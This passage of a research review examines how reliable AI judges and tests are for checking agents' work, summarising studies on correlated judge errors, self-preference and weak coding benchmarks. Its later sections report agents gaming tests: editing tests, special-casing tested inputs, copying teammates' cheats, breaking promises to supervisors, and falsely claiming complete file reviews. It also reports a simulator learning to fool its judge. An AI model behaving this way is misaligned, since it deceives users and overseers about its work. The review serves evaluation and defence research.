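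effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three judges and ρ = 0.56, this gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 independent opinions, so the second and third judges together add less than half an opinion to the first.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't make them less correlated. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The mixed panel did better, 71% to 68%, on a second set of answers about safety, where the leading models were much less accurate.

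Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the overlap. If the key is wrong on 3% of the pairs, accurate judges will mostly be marked wrong together on those pairs, out of only about 8% that they are marked wrong on in total. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the key barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges. That is less reassuring for accurate judges, because mistakes in the key make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

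*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to point the other way. It compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of agents' work and found that, on average, their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. These figures are hard to interpret without the judges' error rates. If two judges each err independently on 30% of cases, both will be wrong on about 18% of the cases that at least one gets wrong. If each errs on 10%, the figure is about 5%. An overlap of 16% could therefore be close to chance or about three times what chance would produce.

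The judges in that study also erred in different directions. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two overlooked missing steps. A judge that wrongly rejects good work and one that wrongly accepts bad work can't both be wrong about the same item. The difference between the judges matches the split between strict and lenient reviewers that Cuadron and Gupta found in later models. Their reviewers differed a great deal, but none could reliably tell wrong code from right.

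Different kinds of judges can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on cases that human raters had already marked. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. This may be because the models were trained similarly, or because the human raters followed unwritten conventions. If the conventions are the cause, the fault lies in the specification, and adding more judges won't fix it.

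### Checking its own work, a relative's and a stranger's

Accuracy is a misleading way to rate a judge. If a model gets 70% of problems right, a judge that accepts all its answers is right 70% of the time and completely useless. Lu and colleagues use a better measure, called verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The first term is the judge's precision, and the second is the solver's accuracy. The gain is zero for the judge that accepts everything. If 85% of the answers a judge accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. A system that kept asking the solver for new answers until this judge accepted one would end up with about 85% right. When Lu and colleagues ran such a system with up to ten attempts per problem, its actual improvement closely followed the predicted gain.

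In one study of 37 open models on nine sets of problems, models gained least from checking their own answers, a little more from checking those of another model in the same family, and most from checking answers from a different family. Models in the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

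Strong models may gain little because they have already checked their answers while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. Strong models also have less room to improve, since a solver with 90% accuracy can gain at most 10 points. But that limit doesn't explain why better solvers accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers.

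In all three arrangements, gains were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions about science, society or common knowledge. A judge can test a finished Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but confirming a fact requires knowledge of that fact. Judges from the same or another model family tended to help more on tasks that were easier to solve, while self-checking helped little on any task. Freivalds' random test is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, contrary to what Lu and colleagues write, although a model would have to use it unprompted.

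When a reviewer from another model family finds more errors, it may be because the reviewer is different or because it is better. Song addressed this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 43% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But where Song could compare this mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair found 57% and the GPT-5.4 pair found 52%, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the benefit might therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. A lightweight outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model.

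Outside reviewers did better on tutorials, while the original model did better on code. The outside reviewers also wrongly reported that some real features or tools didn't exist, probably because their training hadn't covered them. The experiment was small, and nobody manually checked the software that decided which planted errors each review had found.

### Why a judge accepts its own errors

In the proof experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. This could be self-preference, but Gemini's errors may also have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 had the most trouble with Gemini's solutions too.

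Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated these explanations. They had six small models answer questions about medical images, then had each model judge the wrong answers from all six. Each judgment was made in a fresh session, with nothing to show which model had written the answer. Their statistical analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the judges were and how convincing each model's errors were.

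All six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors than another model's, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher. If a judge accepts half of the other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 90%. In the main test of self-checking, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average.

A judge model may accept a wrong answer for at least three reasons. It may rate answers written in its own style more highly, it may lack the same knowledge that the producer lacked, or the answer's wording may make a wrong claim look right. Rewriting the answer in a neutral style could reduce the first problem, and hiding it while the judge works out its own answer could reduce the third, but neither gives the judge knowledge it doesn't have.

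To isolate the effect of missing knowledge, Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, so that text could not influence them. The models still gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. Guessing would produce some of these repeats, because some medical questions have only a few possible answers. Still, missing knowledge or poor reading of the image seems to explain most of the errors in this setting. The models were small, and reading medical images is probably one of their weaker skills.

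To isolate the effect of style, an experiment has to vary how an answer reads independently of whether it is right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that paired long answers with questions they didn't address, and judges still gave the answers high scores. Another earlier study found that judges rated text more highly than people did when the wording was predictable to the judge. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so this could lead a judge to favour its own work even without recognising it.

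Persuasion is easiest to see when researchers change only what the judge gives credit for. When Wang and colleagues told their judge to ignore self-praise, it marked self-praising answers far more strictly, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its earlier leniency.

Ansari and colleagues used a different design with recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For every answer, the measure of self-preference was

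average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Every judge favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average. All the judges ranked the same answers, so a model can't get a high bias score merely by writing good ones. The bias shrank slightly when the researchers revealed which model wrote each answer, so it doesn't seem to depend on favouring a brand name. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

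This design separates self-preference from answer quality, but it can't distinguish whether a model prefers its own answers for their style or because they match what it believes. A model that believes a certain drug is the best treatment will recommend it and also rank that recommendation highly. The other judges' average may also be wrong.

Self-preference is also not universal. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to risks to children, found no strong sign that judge models were more lenient towards models from their own family.

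A bias that many model judges share is harder to detect, because comparing the judges with each other doesn't reveal it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of samples of their behaviour by model judges and by people. The judges' ratings tended to match the models' self-descriptions in a way that human ratings of the same samples didn't. Length, formatting and enthusiastic wording didn't account for the match. A model judge might therefore confirm an agent's account of itself where a person would not.

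### Using disagreement as a warning

If agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right, disagreement may still be a useful sign that it is wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising one model's answer is to another. The second model doesn't write anything. It reads the question and the answer, and the software records the probability p that it gave to each piece of the answer. The surprise is

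exp(−average of ln p)

Suppose an answer has two pieces. If the second model gives each a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 2. If it gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 10. In Gorbett and Jana's example, a model confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The error can't be detected from that model's confidence, but a second model assigns "1942" a low probability because the right year is 1941.

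The score for such a signal is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher value than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a broad test of knowledge, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. In one pair of equally large models from different families, the second model's surprise scored 0.90 and the first model's uncertainty scored 0.50. A bigger gap in ability between the models didn't make the signal more accurate on this test, so a second model of the same size may be enough.

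On several trivia tests, the first model's own uncertainty was a better guide to its mistakes than the second model's surprise at its answers. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The second model also can't flag a mistake it would have made itself, because that answer wouldn't surprise it. If leading models' errors overlap as much as Hossain and colleagues found, comparing two of them will miss many of the mistakes that matter most.

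*JuryProbe* (2026) describes a fact-checking procedure that accounts for errors that judges share. When a panel of judges accepts a claim but the risk of a shared error seems high, the procedure also checks the claim against sources.

### Giving the judge something to check against

Despite these failures, model judges can handle claims that fixed rules can't, such as whether a cited passage supports a conclusion. A judge can also be useful without being able to produce the work it checks. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could recognise a fact as true, and reject a false version, before they could recall the fact. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar gap between recognition and recall on old share prices and basketball scores, which the web covers unevenly.

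This seems to conflict with the small gains that Lu and colleagues found on factual questions. One reason may be that several of their factual tests were multiple choice. A solver that sees the right answer among the options only has to recognise it, so a judge has no advantage. The advantage that Davidson and colleagues found also disappears once a model has learned a fact well enough to recall it.

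Recognition can also fail when a fact has changed. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both the old and the new one as correct. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. Similarly, if an agent uses a command that a software library has since replaced, a judge that learned both versions might approve it.

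A judge that can consult a source doesn't have to rely on memory. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges with access to the source document had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.775, while those without it reached at most 0.587. On a combined measure of how many errors a judge found and how many of its alarms were justified, a Gemini judge with the document scored 0.336 and Claude Opus without it scored 0.217. Access to the document therefore mattered more than which of those two models did the judging. Researchers have also built model judges that read the records of an agent's work and can compare the agent's report with them.

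Evidence helps only if the judge uses it. When Jin and colleagues replaced a medical image with a similar but different one, their judges still accepted 66% of the wrong answers and 70% of the right answers they had accepted with the original image. Turning each answer into a small, concrete question about the image worked better. The model answered the original question again and, if the new answer differed, identified a visible feature that would distinguish the two answers. A fresh session then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the judge had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones. All the sessions used the same model, so the improvement came from the procedure, not from consulting a different model.

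Agents with tools can also check their work by running it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. Nearly all of them tried to check their results. When a check signalled an error, it was right 93% of the time, but many wrong results produced no signal, so a clean run is much weaker evidence than a failed one. The agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

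An external check can help an agent even when it gives very little information. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of 20 requests, each building on the last. Whenever the work failed hidden tests, the agent received one message saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work. The share of series the agents completed rose from 51% to 59%. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds.

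The message was useful because it was nearly always true. In a further trial with two of the models, Cuadron and Gupta also rejected some correct work at random. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered results by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the improvement. The strict model reviewers in the same study also rejected about half of the correct code, so they would make poor substitutes for the hidden tests.

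## Experiments in which agents pass the test without doing the task

Cuadron and Gupta used hidden tests as their standard of correctness. Such tests share no training with an agent, but they can still pass incorrect work. Sometimes an agent tries to do the task but makes a mistake that the tests don't cover. At other times it looks for anything that will pass, and can exploit even a small gap in the tests.

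### How retries weaken a check

Suppose a set of tests wrongly passes 2% of bad attempts, and an agent that can't do the task may try 50 times. All 50 attempts fail with probability 0.98⁵⁰, so

P(a bad attempt gets through) = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Tests that catch 98% of bad attempts therefore let bad work through almost two times in three.

This assumes that the attempts are independent. If an agent makes the same mistake 50 times, a fixed test gives the same result each time, so its chance of passing stays at 2%. Feedback raises the chance of passing. On a test with ten yes-or-no cases, a random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, so 50 independent guesses succeed about 5% of the time. If the agent can see which cases it got wrong, it can reverse those answers and pass on the second attempt. If it sees only the number of wrong answers, it can change one answer at a time and pass within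 eleven attempts. Either way, it passes without being able to solve the problem that the cases came from.

Retries also do harm when the agent is often right. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks, of which it can solve 50 with a 50% chance on each attempt and can never solve the other 50. The tests accept every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, about 27 tasks pass, and 6% of those passes are wrong. With up to 50 attempts per task, about 82 pass, and 40% of those passes are wrong. The agent soon passes the tasks it can solve, so most later passes are wrong answers to the tasks it can't. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern with real coding tests, mainly on tasks whose tests were poor. When each accepted wrong answer was penalized, further attempts soon stopped helping and could make the overall result worse.

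The 2% can also change when the agent changes. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, so users should measure a check's error rate again whenever they change the model. A stronger model probably makes fewer of the obvious mistakes that tests were written to catch.

### Tests that miss honest mistakes

Much of the evidence on weak tests comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of real problems from twelve open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen part of the collection and published 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified.

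The projects' own developers wrote these tests to accompany a particular fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files the developers changed along with that fix, so it can miss damage elsewhere. The study used a tool that generates tests on which an agent's change and the developers' fix behave differently. In one example, from the algebra library SymPy, the agent's version had passed the benchmark's tests but did not raise an error that the developers' version correctly raised.

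*SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 changes that had passed the tests. Some handled only part of the problem and ignored unusual cases that the developers' fix covered. Others edited different files from the ones the developers had changed. In a third group, the solution had leaked to the model.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into these projects. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. METR used this figure as the baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers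 approved 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when tests did. Maintainers rejected some changes because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem, but not all the rejected changes were wrong, since others were rejected for verbose code or for ignoring a project's conventions. The study covered 95 tasks and used real maintainers, whereas METR had previously compared tests with its own staff's reviews on 18 much larger tasks.

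METR points out that the agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not describe current agents.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, neither of which is that wrong work was passing. One is that the tests reject correct work. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned.

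METR's maintainers checked 27 problems for wrongly rejected changes and found such a change for only one problem. OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that models kept failing.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training. The projects are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the developers' fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

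OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. In 9.4% of all the tasks, human reviewers judged the main fault to be tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put this figure at 4.1%. Both reviews were limited to tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, partly from traces of failed attempts. The filter may have missed tasks where wrong work passes, since a pass gives no reason to investigate.

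### Grading code as a maintainer would

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a change. Maintainers write the criteria for their own projects. Ordinary tests check most of what the code does, and a model judge rates qualities such as readability. In one task from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that printed the right warnings but failed an essential criterion, because a later change to the warning function could have sent parts of the same message to different places. No test of the program's current behaviour would have revealed this problem.

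Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, adds criteria for problems that an agent should notice without being told. For example, if the request describes a fault in one part of the program and a similar part has the same fault, the agent should fix both. In the web shop, the agent would need to check whether the password-reset page also accepts an empty password.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. A solution scores zero if it fails an essential criterion and otherwise gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets, so these scores are not the percentages of changes that maintainers would accept. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. Epoch AI, an outside research group, labels the previous version "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1* and labels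 SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

When a wrong solution passes an ordinary test, it is often unclear whether the agent made a mistake or exploited the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by changing the tests so that they contradicted the task description. For example, the task might be to write a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions told agents to follow the description over the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. Any solution that passed therefore broke the instructions.

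Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer was wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required two incompatible results, so no consistent program could pass. They had a model make the changes to 349 SWE-bench problems and 103 shorter programming-contest problems. For the SWE-bench problems, they confirmed that both the developers' real fix and the unchanged code failed the altered tests.

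GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. More capable models generally broke the instructions more often, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others left the tests alone but wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from every other case.

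Agents were more likely to exploit the altered tests on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty doesn't explain this behaviour. The percentages don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where it is possible to pass most tests honestly. But Zhong and colleagues also had model judges look for exploits among solutions to the original tasks. The researchers read some of the flagged solutions themselves, and most were real exploits.

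Small changes to the instructions and the set-up made a large difference in some cases. These are results on conflicting tasks:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
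| A way to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told agents to follow the description and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so an agent that passed was still following one of the two instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 broke the rules more than 85% of the time even when the instructions no longer mentioned passing the tests. The option to stop probably helped because an agent that found a faulty test could end the task without passing or failing. This option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

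As the retry arithmetic predicts, agents passed more often when they could submit several times and see which tests failed. Their average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks, where the feedback helped them repair real mistakes, and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting tasks, where it helped them satisfy tests that no honest solution could pass.

Model judges were unreliable, catching 86% to 89% of the exploits on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the altered test required the outdated behaviour that the task had asked the agent to replace. The agent kept that behaviour and justified it as compatibility with older software, and the judge accepted the explanation.

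### Training a model to please its grader

Agents may satisfy tests they know to be wrong because training rewarded them for passing tests. This is hard to establish from ordinary behaviour, because a model that follows its users' wishes acts the same as one that follows its grader's whenever those wishes agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues distinguished between these motives by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in code and users who preferred double ones, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. If each copy then favoured the style it associated with the grader, the grader's preference influenced the model more than the users'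 did.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four sets the researchers examined most closely, and the results were mixed on the other two. The models' behavior in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed little.

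The same method gave a more worrying result on honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so most of the difference between its two rates came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

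Models that had learned to exploit tests also shifted more towards the style the grader was said to prefer. In one open model, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training. In another, it rose only from 2 to 15. These experiments don't show how the released version of o3 behaves, but they suggest that users can learn only so much from a passed test. A model that follows its grader may work well on tasks that appear likely to be tested and less well on others, and repeating the same kind of test won't reveal the difference.

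### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code, so one agent can copy another's exploit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, using problems from ImpossibleBench. Every agent's instructions prohibited treating the tested cases specially, and an agent could stop and report that the test was faulty.

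In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system would accept code if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record but not the sentence.

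Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The effect appeared in all the OpenAI models that Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

An accepted cheat could work as permission, or it could show agents how to pass. The evidence supports both explanations. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but the rate remained very high. In another experiment, a model judge reviewed each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. These cheats still did harm because other agents could read them, and 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated themselves.

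Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating spread in these networks even though no submissions were marked as accepted. It didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

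Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unknown how often such a chain starts in real use. Even if the spread is uncommon, it matters to a user who compares several agents' answers, because agents trained differently can make the same mistake after reading the same record.

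### A simulator that learned to reassure the judge

In all these cases an agent exploits a check on its own work, but the simulated environment an agent works in can also learn to exploit a check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return, so that developers can train agents without running real software. Agents trained in about 4,000 simulated environments improved by 4.3 points on one benchmark and 7.1 on another.

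A model judge scored the simulator's predictions during training. Yang and colleagues report that the simulator learned to insert claims of success into the predicted tool results, or to repeat the judge's criteria there. Its scores rose, but its predictions did not become more accurate.

This undermines a record's usual advantage over a report. If a trained model supplies the tool results, the log accurately records text that may have been generated to score well with a judge. An agent trained in such an environment could also learn to treat failed work as successful.

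Some judges are harder to fool. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, though answers built to exploit the structure of the judge's instructions did much better.

### How well the defences work

The most direct evidence is for hiding the tests from agents. In ImpossibleBench, this cut the pass rate on impossible SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, and the few remaining passes mostly came from solutions that tried to allow for unexpected tests. Hiding the tests also lowered agents' scores on the original tasks, probably because agents use tests to find their own mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but not against agents that wrote special code for the tested cases.

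Hidden tests can still be weak, as SWE-bench shows, and they don't always stay hidden. Højmark and colleagues cite a METR evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test set. An owner can reduce this risk by giving agents some visible tests and keeping others for a single final check. Vaid recommends that teams mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but didn't test whether this would stop cheating from spreading.

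Random tests have a strong theoretical basis. Freivalds' test works against any producer that can't predict the random numbers, and code that recognises specific test cases is useless if new ones are generated after the agent submits. New cases also make feedback from the last attempt less helpful. But random tests easily miss rare faults. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 passes 200 random tests with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 21 faulty programs passed all 200 random tests.

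A program also has to determine the right result for each random input, which is easy for some rules. For example, the web shop's owner could generate thousands of wrong passwords and confirm that the login refuses them all. But if the generator always includes a password field, it will never produce the request without one. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Vaid tried random tests against agents that were looking for exploits, so the case for these tests is based on theory and on experiments with honest mistakes.

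If someone else writes the tests, the agent can't build its own misunderstanding into them, but they may still be incomplete. Independent developers wrote the weak tests in SWE-bench. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding procedure, in which each task's writer tries to pass the checks with a deliberately wrong solution, and then with a correct solution that differs from the expected one. This tests for false acceptances and false rejections before any agent starts work. When agents write their own tests, the benchmark runs them on the original faulty code, where they must fail. The web shop's owner could do the same with the 42 tests.

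Lu, Pan and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe it once as a lower rate of false acceptances and elsewhere as a reduction in both false acceptances and false rejections. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, instructions and grading methods, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the improvement came from having independent authors or from having them attack their own tests.

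The evidence for keeping a check out of training is mostly indirect. A model can't learn a check's gaps from rewards if that check never affects its reward, but Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that training on other graders can still teach the model to look for whatever a grader will reward. The check's answers also have to stay out of the training text, which is why Cognition doesn't plan to publish FrontierCode's tasks.

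A held-out check can also become less reliable when developers use it to choose between models. A developer who trains a new version each time the check rejects the last one is retrying just as an agent would. If the check wrongly passes 2% of bad versions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 bad versions passes is again 64%.

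## Agents' reports compared with records of their work

An agent can also mislead its user by claiming work it didn't do, without exploiting any test. Researchers have measured how often this happens by comparing agents' reports with records of the work or with the final result.

### Which files did the agent open?

The most direct evidence comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026). Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. In each, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. One task is to vet 240 mathematical proofs, and another is to turn 519 documents about a software team's backlog into a plan. The other three are reviews of program code, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the tasks are feasible, and each collection fits in the context window (the amount of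 text a model can take in at once) of all eight commercial models in the study.

Those eight models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

Software identified the files an agent had opened by searching the results of its tool calls for lines that appear in only one file of the collection. Suppose two files of the web shop's code both contain "import database", but only the second contains "refund_limit = 500". If "refund_limit = 500" turns up in a result, the agent has seen at least part of the second file. If only "import database" turns up, it could have come from either file. A file's name in a command doesn't show that the agent read the file, because an agent can list or compile a file without any of its contents reaching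 the model. The software also counted lines read by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts.

This mechanical check counts a file as opened from a single unique line. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs.

Skipping files can be sensible if the agent tells the user. The agent admitted the gap in only 152 of the 774 incomplete reviews. It didn't mention the gap in 213, and it claimed to have read everything in the other 409. Smyth and colleagues count both of the latter groups as misleading, for a total of 80.4% of incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs. The misleading share of incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

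Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another run, Claude Opus 5 described its review of 221 code files as "not a sample" after opening 175 of them. In one proof review, however, Opus 5 was exact about what it had not read. It reported reading 74 proofs line by line and named 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its account.

### The part that still needed a model

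A log shows which files an agent opened, but someone still has to decide what the agent's report means. GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", though it had never opened 85 of them. The statement was true, so no log would contradict it, but many readers would take it to mean that the agent had opened every module.

Smyth and colleagues had a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, make this decision from the agent's report and the list of unopened files. They ran each of the 774 judgments eight times, and all eight agreed in 91% of cases. The judge was therefore consistent, although it could have misread the same phrase eight times. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or only failed to mention the unopened files, so the total number of misleading reports is more reliable than the split between those two groups. The 67.9%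 figure doesn't depend on the judge.

Some doubtful claims also pass the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs, but it had seen at least part of each and only 57% of the unique lines overall. The benchmark counted this as a complete review because the model had opened every file.

### Missed defects

Each collection contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Smyth and colleagues recorded in advance which lines an agent would have to read to find each defect.

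| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Most of this difference was due to unread lines. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had received all the relevant lines, and only 2% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed even more, probably in part because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew some files were unread, whereas users who believe a false claim of full review have no reason to look again.

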